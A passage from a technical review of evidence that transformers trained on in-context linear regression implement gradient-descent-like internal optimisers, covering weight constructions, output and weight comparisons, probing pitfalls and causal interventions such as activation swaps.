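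In all these designs, people chose the form of the objective and the method of descent. Training set the keys, values and gates, which determine the regression problem that each head solves. Von Oswald and colleagues write that MesaNet's objectives are learned in training but its optimisers are not. A MesaNet therefore doesn't contain an internal optimiser in the sense of one that training produced. It could still help anyone searching for one, because a probe or intervention that fails to detect the solver in a MesaNet is unlikely to detect one in an ordinary transformer.

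### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A hand-built layer proves only that suitable weights exist. As Ahn and colleagues point out, transformers can implement a huge range of algorithms given the right weights, but training has to find those weights by minimising a non-convex loss, and it could arrive at different ones.

Ahn and colleagues proved that one step of preconditioned gradient descent is the best that any single layer of linear attention can do on their task. The proof covers every setting of the layer's matrices, not just those that implement gradient-like algorithms. They note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved shortly afterwards that training by gradient descent reaches this optimum.

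The results for deeper networks are much weaker. Ahn and colleagues forced most entries of the weight matrices to zero, which leaves only networks that perform some kind of preconditioned gradient descent. Their analysis can therefore only tell us which preconditioner the best network uses. Even with this restriction, for an arbitrary number of layers, they showed only that some networks preconditioned by the inverse covariance have a training loss whose slope is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a point need not be the best one, and they prove that the loss can have several such points. In their experiments, three-layer networks did converge to the predicted form, with a loss near zero.

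Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, got further by studying networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. They proved that the best such network, again with most entries fixed at zero, performs several steps of gradient descent with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance. They also proved that an idealised form of training converges to this solution when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. Their theorem about the optimum assumes very long contexts, with more than 650 million pairs for two passes through the layer and ten-dimensional inputs. In their experiments, however, the preconditioner was close to the predicted one even with fewer pairs than input dimensions. They left open whether training also converges this way when each layer has its own weights.

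The optimal algorithm can also differ from the textbook version. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) worked out the best preconditioner for two layers with shared weights and two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 pairs it only rescales the gradient, but with 15 or more it also rotates the gradient. A researcher who expected only rescaling would find that the weights of such a network didn't match, even though the network was still running preconditioned gradient descent.

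For classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training converges quickly to a unique minimum for a training loss that depends on just two numbers.

Sometimes a trained network does better than the known construction would allow. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights with which three layers of linear attention approximate two gradient steps when the context is long. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small trained network with an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to that of four well-tuned gradient steps. That construction needs a slightly larger network for just two steps, so the trained one seems too small for four. Either a smaller network can implement gradient descent in attention,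 or this network does something else.

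## Comparing a trained model's outputs and weights with the candidate

A hand-built layer that performs a gradient step is a small network, so a researcher can run it on the same contexts as a trained one. If both run the same algorithm, they should make the same predictions, including the same errors. In the simplest networks, they should also have the same weights once the researcher corrects for scale. Most published evidence comes from comparing predictions, which is easier than comparing weights but provides less evidence about the algorithm.

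### The 2022 procedure

For their ten-pair, ten-dimensional regression tasks, von Oswald and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, drew the linear rules from a normal distribution, and added no noise. Each training step used 2,048 new sequences, and the loss was the squared error on the query alone.

The control was the hand-built layer with $W_0 = 0$, which leaves only the learning rate to set. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks, so they tuned the control to do regression well, not to imitate the trained network. They then compared it with the trained network on 10,000 validation tasks.

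Even at the best learning rate, one gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error on this problem, although ten noiseless pairs are enough to determine a ten-dimensional rule exactly. This helps the experimenter, because a network can match the one-step control only if its errors are equally large.

### What each measure can show

The crudest measure is average loss. If the true answer is 6 and one network predicts 5 while another predicts 7, their squared errors are equal but their predictions are 2 apart. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the trained model's prediction and the candidate's for each query.

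The next measure is the sensitivity, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query. When a prediction has the form $w\cdot x$, the sensitivity is $w$, the implicit model itself, so comparing sensitivities covers every possible query. The cosine similarity of two sensitivities is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. In the number-pair example, $w=1$ and $w=2$ have a cosine similarity of 1, although they predict 3 and 6 for the query 3. The 2022 comparison therefore also includes the distance between the sensitivities.

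Cosine similarities below 1 are hard to judge without a reference point. For the ten-dimensional task, a rough calculation gives a similarity of about 0.7 between one gradient step and the exact solution, so two quite different algorithms can look fairly similar.

Inputs outside the training range are more revealing. Suppose all the inputs in the number-pair example double, which also doubles the targets. The pairs are now (2, 4) and (4, 8), the query is 6 and the true answer is 12. One gradient step at the old learning rate predicts $0.1\times(4\times 2+8\times 4)\times 6 = 24$, which is twice the true answer, whereas it predicted half the true answer before the doubling. A network that solved for $w$ exactly would answer 12, so one that overshoots as gradient descent does is probably not an exact solver. Von Oswald and colleagues ran this test by widening the range of the inputs. They also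 multiplied the hidden rule by a constant, but that test is weaker because any method whose predictions are proportional to the targets scales its errors the same way.

If a trained layer has learned an update rule, the rule should also work when applied repeatedly. Von Oswald and colleagues applied a layer trained for a single step up to 50 times in a row. At first both the trained layer and the hand-built control diverged, because a learning rate chosen for one step was too large to repeat. With every update multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily and to the same degree. With other multipliers, the control was slightly more robust, so the match depends partly on the choice of 0.75.

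The last measure averages the trained weights with those of the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues first divided the trained key–query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the other matrix product by the same number, which removed the ambiguity of scale between the two. They then averaged both products with those of the construction and ran the resulting network. If the trained layer had reached its answers in an unrelated way, this network would probably perform badly. Bad performance is harder to interpret than good performance, because two networks can compute the same function with weights that differ by more than a simple rescaling.

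### Results by depth

| Trained network | Closest candidate | Numbers tuned | Match in outputs | Match in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One gradient step | 1 | Almost exact | Averaging leaves the loss unchanged |
| One linear layer applied twice | Two steps of GD++ | 2 | Almost exact | Averaging works |
| Five separate linear layers | Five steps of GD++ | 10 | Almost exact, but worse far outside the training range | Averaging works only for some random seeds |
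| One softmax layer with two heads | One gradient step | 1 | Good but not exact | The two heads together approximate the construction |

The single linear layer matched gradient descent on every measure, and its rescaled weights visibly resemble the construction. This fits the proof by Ahn and colleagues that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and the 2022 experiment used uniform ones, but the experiment shows much the same thing, that training found the best solution the layer could implement.

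The match also depended on the number of training tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer repeatedly on the same 128 tasks, it did not align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 tasks, the alignment was almost perfect.

The looped network, which applied one layer twice, resembled plain gradient descent early in training. It then outperformed two steps of plain gradient descent and resembled it less. The network matched again when compared instead with GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step.

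For a network with five separate layers, the candidate needed a learning rate and a value of $\gamma$, the strength of the input transformation, for each layer. These ten numbers are few compared with the network's roughly 2,400 weights. But the match is less informative because the network's loss was close to zero. An implicit model with almost no error must be close to the true rule, so its cosine similarity with any accurate method will be close to 1.

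Tests outside the training range should help distinguish the trained model from the candidate, since methods that are accurate within that range can fail differently outside it. However, von Oswald and colleagues had to clip the token values of both networks to between −10 and 10 to keep the deeper models stable. Clipping limits how far either loss can rise, so it probably hides some of the differences. Even with clipping, the match was visibly worse for the five-layer model than for the shallower ones.

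The failure of weight averaging at five layers is only weak evidence against GD++, because a scale factor in one layer can compensate for another several layers later, and the correction treated each layer separately. The failure does mean that the evidence for GD++ in this model comes from the model's outputs. The same is true of a twelve-layer network with MLPs and four heads per layer, whose outputs also resembled GD++.

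Softmax models matched less well, even with the second head that corrects for the softmax. With only one head, the sensitivities differed clearly from the control's. With two heads, the off-diagonal entries of the heads' key–query products had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, leaving a matrix close to the construction's diagonal one. Adding LayerNorm, which normalises each token's vector in standard transformers, to a linear network also made the loss and the alignment worse. That network did better than gradient descent on unusually large inputs, so it was not running quite the same algorithm.

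Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network, with a softmax in its first layer, on inputs and targets in separate tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. This follows from the theory, without any tuning, if the first layer is used to combine each input and its target into one token, which leaves only the second layer for gradient descent.

### Next-token prediction

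The 2022 networks trained directly on regression, so perhaps it isn't surprising that they learned to do it. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict the next element at every position of a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the basic experiments, each sequence had 50 observations, each a vector of ten numbers. Every sequence had its own random orthogonal matrix, which turned each observation into the next by rotating or reflecting it without changing its length.

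A single linear layer again matched one gradient step when given tokens that already combined neighbouring observations. Its loss fell with context length just as the control's did, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones barely worsened its performance. Von Oswald and colleagues needed both the learning rate and the initial model $\Phi_0$, a ten-by-ten matrix, to fit the layer's outputs perfectly. The layer also matched one gradient step on sequences that shrank over time.

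In a useful negative control, all sequences shared one matrix, so the network could store it in its weights instead of learning it from the context. In this setting, one linear layer did far better than a gradient step, and its weights showed less structure. A trained model can therefore fail to match the candidate, even with the same architecture and training method.

Deep linear networks were harder to describe. The two matrix products that define one head of the six-layer model contain 3,200 numbers. Most of these were close to zero, and the rest lay on the diagonals of square blocks. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with the identity matrix multiplied by the block's mean diagonal value. This description has 16 parameters per head, 0.5% of the original number, and it reached the same loss. Averaging it with the trained weights also barely raised the loss.

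This shows that the model learned something simple, but not necessarily an optimiser. Von Oswald and colleagues called the compressed expression "convoluted" and found it difficult to connect to their theoretical construction. The block structure could also arise because the task is the same in all directions. Any good algorithm for the task is likely to treat all directions alike, and a multiple of the identity is the simplest matrix that does so.

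For deep networks, they therefore compared the performance of a $k$-layer network with that of $k$ steps of the candidate procedure, which repeatedly corrects the query before a final gradient step. They tuned the procedure's parameters to give the best predictions after $k$ steps, not to reproduce the transformer. Linear networks and the procedure performed almost equally well. The six-layer model came close to exact least squares without reaching it, so the finite number of steps seems to matter.

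The comparison also worked for standard transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and LayerNorm, which received ordinary tokens. As context length grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly like the errors of three and seven steps of the candidate. For sequences with hidden states or nonlinear dynamics, von Oswald and colleagues gave the control the right features in advance, either several past observations joined together or the nonlinear functions that generated the data. The comparison on these tasks therefore assumes that the transformer found equivalent features by itself.

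### Equal errors from different algorithms

Sceptics of the 2022 result object that two networks can have the same loss, and even make the same predictions, without using the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) give an example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned them into transformers. Four programs sorted the list and two counted to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

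Researchers can distinguish these networks by their internal representations but not by their accuracy. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting method averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva consider agreement with a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements it.

The same problem arises in regression. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* compares the error of its small network with that of gradient descent at several learning rates and numbers of steps. The errors match at four steps with a learning rate of 0.5, although the network is apparently too small to perform four steps. The match is not very surprising, because both the learning rate and the number of steps could be adjusted to match a single error.

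This objection does little to weaken the 2023 one-layer result, because two linear layers with the same matrix products perform the same computation. It is much stronger against the 2023 results for standard transformers. Matching a whole curve of errors is harder than matching one number, but each point on the curve is still an average, so two networks could share the curve while making different mistakes on individual sequences. Comparing their predictions sequence by sequence would be a stricter test. Von Oswald and colleagues instead looked for traces of the procedure in the activations.

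### How much a linear layer can express

A second objection is that linear attention can represent so few functions that a match with gradient descent is almost guaranteed. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this. It proves that in any linear transformer given regression pairs in this format, the prediction at every layer has the form $w\cdot x_{\text{test}}$, where $w$ depends on the context but not on the query. This holds for all weights, including random ones. The architecture therefore guarantees an implicit linear model, one of the five parts of an internal optimiser, so finding one in a linear transformer is not evidence that training produced it.

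However, the architecture does not determine how $w$ depends on the context, which is where the learning happens. Different weights give different rules for computing $w$, and most of them are useless for regression. Despite its name, a linear attention layer's output is not a linear function of its tokens, because the layer multiplies targets by inputs and by the query. Doubling every number in the earlier example therefore raised the prediction eightfold, from 3 to 24.

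Vladymyrov and colleagues also found a task on which linear transformers learned a better method than GD++. They added noise to the targets and varied its level between sequences. The best method for this task relies less on the data when the noise is high, but GD++ behaved as though every sequence had the same noise level. The trained transformers did better partly by shrinking their predictions by an amount that depended on the size of the targets, which partly indicates the noise level. The transformers also used a form of momentum, in which past gradients influence later updates.

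These results and the 2023 experiment with a shared matrix answer the strong version of the objection, because they show that linear transformers can do other things, and do them when that improves performance on the task. Vladymyrov and colleagues also restricted each head to four parameters and got nearly the same performance as with full matrices, even though the algorithm was not GD++. A short description of the weights is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, since several algorithms can have one.

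A narrower version of the objection is that softmax networks need not behave like linear ones. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by replacing one attention layer at a time in trained softmax transformers with a linear layer trained to imitate it. They varied the number of input dimensions from 4 to 60. With enough dimensions, the replacement hardly changed the loss, except in the first layer, which binds neighbouring tokens and needs the softmax to do so. The linear theory therefore seems to be a reasonable approximation for these transformers on these synthetic sequences, though a worse one when inputs have few dimensions. The experiment did not test how softmax layers behave on text.

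### Whether GD++ was chosen to fit

The third objection is that von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++, a method with extra parameters, only after plain gradient descent failed to match the deeper networks. Sceptics suspect that with enough freedom to adjust the candidate, some version was bound to fit. They also ask why a single layer should learn plain gradient descent if GD++ is better.

The extra transformation in GD++ changes the inputs to the next layer. A single layer has no next layer, so $\gamma$ cannot affect its prediction, and GD++ is the same as plain gradient descent. For the same reason, the last of the five values of $\gamma$ in the five-layer comparison does nothing, which leaves nine numbers that affect the prediction.

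The suspicion about tuning is only partly justified. According to an appendix to the 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained the learning rates and $\gamma$ with the same set-up as the transformers, so the target was presumably low regression error rather than similarity. They also read $\gamma$ from the weights of trained looped networks and found values of 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for contexts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 pairs. These were close to, but slightly smaller than, the best values they could calculate from the spread of the data. That agreement would be a coincidence if $\gamma$ were an arbitrary fitting parameter.

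Later theory also makes GD++ look less arbitrary. Ahn and colleagues showed that, when inputs have no preferred direction, it corresponds to a point of zero slope in the training loss, where training could stop. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable parameters, GD++ converges about as fast as Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The term "gradient descent" therefore describes GD++ only loosely.

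The 2023 comparison avoids the problem of tuning for fit, but it tests yet another candidate. There was a good mathematical reason to switch to correcting the query, since stacked gradient steps no longer work as intended when positions see only earlier tokens. But the hypothesis changed from plain gradient descent to GD++ to an iterative solver, so no single hypothesis passed a test at each stage. Each experiment tests a specific version, and the results support the claim that transformers "do gradient descent" only in the version that passed.

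### Fixing the candidate in advance

The best protection against this problem is to write down the candidate before looking at the trained network. The description should include the algorithm, the number of steps for a given depth, any free parameters and the results that would count as a mismatch. Sometimes no parameter needs to be free, as with Ahn and colleagues' formula for the learning rate of a single linear layer.

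Any necessary tuning should aim for good performance on the task and use different data from the comparison. A candidate will often fail anyway, and revising it is a normal part of research. But confirming the revised candidate requires newly trained networks, not the ones used to revise it, and preferably a different distribution of tasks. The revised candidate must be fixed beforehand.

A candidate's free parameters include choices as well as numbers. The number of steps, the form of preconditioning and the damping factor of 0.75 can all be adjusted to fit the data. What a parameter can do matters more than how many there are. In the 2023 control with a shared matrix, a gradient step with a free $\Phi_0$ could have matched a network that learned nothing from its context, by starting from the shared matrix with a learning rate of zero. Its predictions would still have been as accurate as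 the noise allowed.

A comparison is also easier to interpret if the researcher scores at least one rival, such as exact least squares, on the same measures. If the rival scores almost as well as the candidate, the test does not distinguish between them, and the researcher needs contexts on which their predictions differ. Very short contexts and unusually large inputs are worth trying first.

The comparison should cover several training runs separately, because an average over runs can hide differences in mechanism. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* proposes that a small transformer computes the least-squares answer directly, using LayerNorm for the division. The proposed formula only partly reproduced the trained network's output, and in one run the network may not have used LayerNorm for the division.

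## Looking for the optimiser's parts in the activations

When comparing outputs doesn't settle which algorithm the transformer uses, researchers can also check the activations, because each candidate algorithm requires certain quantities to be present at certain points in the network. For each of the five parts of an internal optimiser, they can look for such a quantity, and also change something and predict the effect.

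| Part | What the activations should contain | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | An input and its target at the same position | Disable the head that copies one to the other |
| Implicit model | The fitted weights, or sums that determine them | Swap the weights between two contexts |
| Inner objective | An error on the context pairs that shrinks from layer to layer | Alter a remaining error and see whether later layers correct for it |
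| Update rule | A prediction or query that moves by the calculated amount at each layer | Remove a layer, or replace it with a simpler one |
| Read-out | The current prediction, in the dimensions that supply the output | Swap the query's activations between two contexts |

Work on regression-trained transformers has concentrated on the middle column.

### Pairs of inputs and targets

A gradient step multiplies an input by the error in its target, so both must first reach the same position. Von Oswald and colleagues tested for this token binding in 2023. They gave standard transformers one observation per token and trained linear probes on the output of the first attention layer. In trained networks, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the output at position 50, but its error rose quickly for observations further back. This matches the candidate algorithm, which pairs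 each observation with its successor.

How far the copying reached depended on the task. When each observation showed only part of the hidden state, probes could also read observations 46, 47 and 48. The theory had predicted a longer reach, although it gives only a minimum number of observations. On nonlinear tasks, the features that generated the sequence became readable from early MLP layers and binding came afterwards, so these networks seem to transform the observations before pairing them.

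A network is unlikely to pass this test by accident. Each vector in these transformers had only four times as many numbers as an observation, so it could not hold 50 separate observations in linearly readable form, and attention had to select the previous one.

The attention weights support this. On average over 2,048 sequences, the first layer of a seven-layer transformer attended only to the current position and the one before it, whatever the data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that attention patterns can often mislead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work by Serrano and Smith showing that the patterns do not reliably indicate causal importance. Here the zero weights are more informative than the high ones, because a head may attend to a token and then discard most of its content,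 but it can't take anything from a token whose weight is zero.

In the 2022 experiment with inputs and targets in separate tokens, von Oswald and colleagues tracked when binding arose as the two-layer network trained. They used partial derivatives to measure how strongly the first layer's output at each position responded to each input token. The output became highly sensitive to the next token, but not to the others, and the loss fell to that of one gradient step only after this change. Training took about ten times longer than with ready-made pairs, and its speed varied a lot between random seeds. The order of events suggests that the second layer could not learn a gradient step until the first supplied it with pairs, but timing alone doesn't prove this.

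Perhaps the best evidence that later layers use the bound pairs is that the networks make the kind of error false pairs would cause. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences of observations, then gave them regression examples as alternating inputs and targets. Binding all neighbours creates false pairs, because it also joins each target to the next input. For example, if each target is twice its input, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 should continue with 6. Binding neighbours yields (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3), of which the second and fourth are false. The multiplier that best fits all four pairs is 1.04, which gives a prediction of 3.12.

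The transformers learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares on all neighbouring pairs produced a similar error curve, including the early rise. Inserting a separator token after each example and tuning only that token improved performance considerably. The token separates each target from the next input, which would explain the improvement, though a tuned token might also help in other ways.

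### Fitted weights

The implicit model is harder to find than the pairs, because in the 2022 construction no token stores its weights. Other procedures should leave more evidence in the activations. Least squares, for example, can start from two sums called moments, one of inputs times targets and one of inputs times inputs. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), these are 10 and 5, and dividing the first by the second gives the multiplier 2.

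There is preliminary evidence that the late layers of small regression-trained transformers encode the moments and the fitted weights non-linearly, so a linear probe could miss them. A more flexible probe may find them, but it could also do some of the regression itself, using data still in the layer.

Finding the moments would not identify the algorithm, because the first step of gradient descent from zero is the sum of inputs times targets, multiplied by a constant, and exact least squares uses the same sum. Finding the weights is more informative, provided the probe can distinguish the fitted weights from the true ones. The two are identical in noiseless contexts with enough pairs, but noise can make them differ. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and noise changes the second target from 4 to 5. The hidden rule still multiplies by 2, but the best fit now multiplies by 2.4, so the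 probe should read 2.4 from an activation that follows the fit.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* fits the final output and two intermediate outputs of its small network, on 1,000 contexts, each with a weighted sum of nine quantities. These include terms of the exact solution, such as the fitted slope times the query. An ordinary probe predicts a quantity from the activations, so it can succeed even if that quantity is a minor part of them. This regression is a more demanding test because it measures how much of the activation the listed quantities explain. However, the list came partly from a search for terms that improved the fit to one of the intermediate outputs, so a high score would not confirm a prediction made in advance.

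### Progress from layer to layer

For the later layers, von Oswald and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. Target probes predict the next observation, $s_{t+1}$, from the activations at position $t$. Preconditioning probes predict the multi-layer candidate's corrected query $\tilde s_t$, which is $s_t$ multiplied by the inverse of $SS^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I$. They trained the preconditioning probes on an approximation of $\tilde s_t$ computed with six steps of Chebyshev iteration. They used a separate probe for each layer and context length. Both kinds of probe became more accurate with depth and context length, in linear-attention networks and in standard transformers.

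Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that training had found a hybrid algorithm, which improves its prediction from layer to layer while also correcting the query. By contrast, in the candidate whose errors had matched those of the transformers, the early layers work only on the query, and the prediction appears in one final step. The corrected query depends on the context only through $SS^{\top}$, from which a linear probe can recover almost nothing about the next observation. If the transformers used this procedure, a target probe should fail until the last layer. The gradual improvement is evidence that they do more than correct the query, even though their errors hardly differ from the candidate's.

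A prediction that becomes easier to read from the activations in later layers and with longer contexts is only weak evidence for an optimiser, because almost any network that predicts well would show the same pattern. The last layer has to contain the prediction, the first layers can't have finished computing it, and every layer adds to the same residual stream. Longer contexts should also make the prediction easier to read in any network that uses its context. The pattern would be more informative if it followed the specific curve that a candidate optimiser implies, such as the remaining error halving at each step in the number-pair example.

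Training a separate probe for each layer can hide how predictions improve from layer to layer. Suppose every context has the inputs 1 and 2 but a different multiplier. The prediction after one step is then always half the right answer. A probe trained on that layer will learn to double it and make no errors, as if the network had already finished. Using one probe for all layers would reveal the steps. The 2023 transformers make this easy because their predictions are the first few numbers in each final vector, and a researcher could read the same numbers at earlier layers. If those numbers didn't show the steps, the result would be ambiguous, since a network may keep an unfinished prediction elsewhere.

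Target probes measure the error on the next observation, which the network has not seen, whereas the inner objective is the error on pairs already in the context. The two errors fall together when contexts are long and noiseless. But an optimiser given only a few pairs can fit them perfectly and still predict the next observation badly, so short contexts would help to separate the two errors. In the 2022 construction, the target slots of the context tokens hold the remaining errors on the context pairs, so checking whether these shrink would test the inner objective more directly.

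The preconditioning probes need their own baseline because the raw observation, which is available from the start, already resembles the corrected query to some extent. This is because the inverse matrix never turns an observation by 90 degrees or more. The corrected query also shrinks as the context grows, because $SS^{\top}$ grows. Unless the researcher divides the probe's error by the size of its target, the error will fall even for a probe that always outputs zero.

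### Replacing a softmax layer with a linear one

In the softmax transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained in 2023, any single attention layer except the first could be replaced with a linear copy, as long as the observations had enough dimensions. This counts against induction heads as the explanation of how the models solve these tasks, because an induction head needs sharp attention to pick out the most similar earlier item, and a linear layer can't provide it.

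Replacing a layer with a linear copy gives better evidence than a probe does of what the network uses, because the later layers have to work with the copy's output. But each test replaced only one layer, and small errors might add up if several were replaced at once. An unchanged average loss can also hide changes on individual sequences. Linear attention can implement many procedures besides optimisation, so a more specific test would compare the copy's weights with those of a hand-built optimisation step.

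### Readable quantities that the network does not use

Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example from arithmetic in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained ten-layer transformers to take three inputs, $N$, $B$ and $D$, and find the digit at position $D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the answer is 15. The textbook method computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by $B$. Three trained networks answered an average of 99.83% of new questions correctly.

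The linear probe results are weak evidence that the networks used the textbook method, because untrained networks with random weights gave much of the same result. At the position of $D$, probes on the trained networks recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction. Predicting the quotient directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave only 0.50, so the trained networks made the quotient much easier to read. But training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' score for the quotient at this position and a perfect score.

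Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions used the quotient. They ran a network on one question but replaced what the output positions read from the position of $D$ with the corresponding values from another question. Using a second question with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, as it should have if the output positions read the quotient from there. When only $D$ differed, the networks gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions took only the value of $D$ from this position, although the quotient was readable there. The experiment doesn't rule out that the networks compute a quotient somewhere else, and Darade and Thorat leave open how the output positions combine the three inputs.

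Untrained networks are an especially important control for in-context regression. A linear attention layer computes its output from sums of products of its tokens, whatever its weights. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) in bound tokens, these sums are 5 for inputs times inputs, 10 for inputs times targets and 20 for targets times targets. Even a layer with random weights therefore multiplies the query by a mixture of these moments, so a probe for moments should do clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one. The networks from 2023 that trained on sequences with a single shared matrix would be another useful control, because they had the same architecture but nothing to learn from the context.

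Shuffling targets gives two more checks. In the first, the researcher trains the probe to match each activation with a quantity from a different context. If that probe still works on new data, its success doesn't depend on what the network computed from the context. In the second, the researcher shuffles the targets inside the context and reruns the network. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 4) and (2, 2). This changes the best multiplier from 2 to 1.6, so a probe for fitted weights should now return 1.6.

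### Changing the activations

A causal intervention with a predicted result would settle whether a network uses a quantity. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists four replacements for an activation: zeros, an average over many inputs, the value from a single other input, and the value from a noisy version of the input. The choice can affect the result. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that output formulas, avoids zeros and noise because they can produce activations unlike any the network normally encounters. If the network then fails, the unusual activation might be the cause.

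Experimenters also need to test both removing a component and replacing its output, because the two tests can give different results. Working with a language model, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that removing heads can destroy an effect merely by disrupting the network. Replacing the heads' outputs can change the answer even when other components would have preserved the effect without those heads. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs a single model in which the two tests give different results.

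Removing part of a network is more informative when there is a candidate algorithm, because the candidate predicts how badly the network should do without that part. For example, a network that binds tokens in its first layer and then takes two gradient steps predicts 4.5 for the number pairs. Without the second step it should predict 3, and without the binding head it should fall back on its initial model and predict 0. These figures would be approximate, because a trained network may have adjusted its steps to one another. Still, a network whose prediction fell to 0 after losing only its last step would match the candidate poorly.

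Swapping activations between two contexts allows an even more precise test. Let context A contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let context B contain (1, 6) and (2, 12). The query is 3 in both. The hand-built two-step network predicts 4.5 for A and 13.5 for B. After one layer, the query token holds a prediction of 3 in A and 9 in B, and the context tokens hold the remaining errors. Now run the network on A, but replace part of its state after the first layer with the corresponding part from B:

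| Replacement after the first layer | Final prediction for context A |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Query token from B | 10.5 |
| Context tokens from B | 7.5 |
| Both | 13.5 |

The two middle rows are the useful ones because neither 10.5 nor 7.5 is the network's normal answer to either context. A network is unlikely to produce both unless its second layer adds a correction based on the remaining errors. In a network that corrects the query and makes its prediction in a final step, the same swap of the query token after the first layer would leave the prediction at 4.5, because the corrected query depends only on the inputs, which are the same in A and B.

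A causal abstraction extends this test to the whole algorithm. The researcher assigns each variable in the candidate, such as the current prediction or a remaining error, to some part of the network's activations. The assignment is correct if changing a variable in the candidate always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. A variable may be spread across many dimensions, so distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for directions in the activations that have the right effect when a researcher swaps the values along them between inputs. Because the search optimises for this effect, the researcher has to test the directions it finds on new contexts.

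*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) studies networks with a bottleneck, where one part compresses the examples into a vector and another part sees only that vector and the query. A linear probe could recover the hidden rule from the bottleneck much better than from the raw examples. Distributed alignment search also found directions in the bottleneck whose values the researchers could change to get the correct predictions for a different rule, which is close to swapping the fitted weights in a regression model.

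This shows that the method can find and control an implicit model. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the bottleneck forces everything the network learns from the examples through one known place. It also does not show how the network computes the rule, and that computation might not involve optimisation. The bottleneck did not improve performance, so there is no reason to expect training to produce one by itself.

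*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) applies activation patching to transformers trained on several families of sparse regression tasks, in which only some input dimensions affect the target. The networks moved from regression on all dimensions to regression on the relevant ones, and their representations of the families changed at the same time. Patching these representations can test whether a network uses them to select the relevant dimensions. This selection is still a choice among families from training, and the network would also have to fit the coefficients.

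The decisive test for ordinary regression-trained transformers would be to swap fitted weights, remaining errors or corrected queries between contexts. The main studies still lack this test, including those by von Oswald and colleagues in 2022 and 2023. Their evidence that networks use the proposed parts comes mainly from the linear copies and the mistakes caused by false pairs, neither of which tests the update rule itself.

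Transplanting layers is another way to test whether different layers do different jobs. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) describes such a test for a twelve-layer transformer trained on nonlinear regression. Probes had suggested that the first four layers transform the inputs and that the rest learn from the examples. The test freezes layers five to twelve and trains only a new input stage on a linear regression task. If the frozen layers contain a general regression procedure, they should need little more than data in the right format to solve the task.

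The strength of the test depends on the new input stage. One version is a full transformer block, which could do part of the regression itself. Two others are linear maps, which leave all the learning from examples to the transplanted layers. In one of the linear versions, each input is already next to its target, so comparing the two linear versions would also show whether the transplanted layers depend on earlier layers for token binding.

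## Telling one learning algorithm from another

Suppose a network receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), then the query 3, and answers 3. It may have taken one gradient step from zero. But it may also have learned in training that the multiplier is always 1 or 4, and settled on 1 because 1 fits the pairs better. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an input on which they disagree. Here it is enough to double every number, which also separates two other rivals:

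| Algorithm | Answer for (1, 2), (2, 4) and query 3 | Answer for (2, 4), (4, 8) and query 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, with $\eta/N = 0.1$ | 3 | 24 |
| Choosing between the known multipliers 1 and 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Copying the target of the input with the largest dot product | 4 | 8 |
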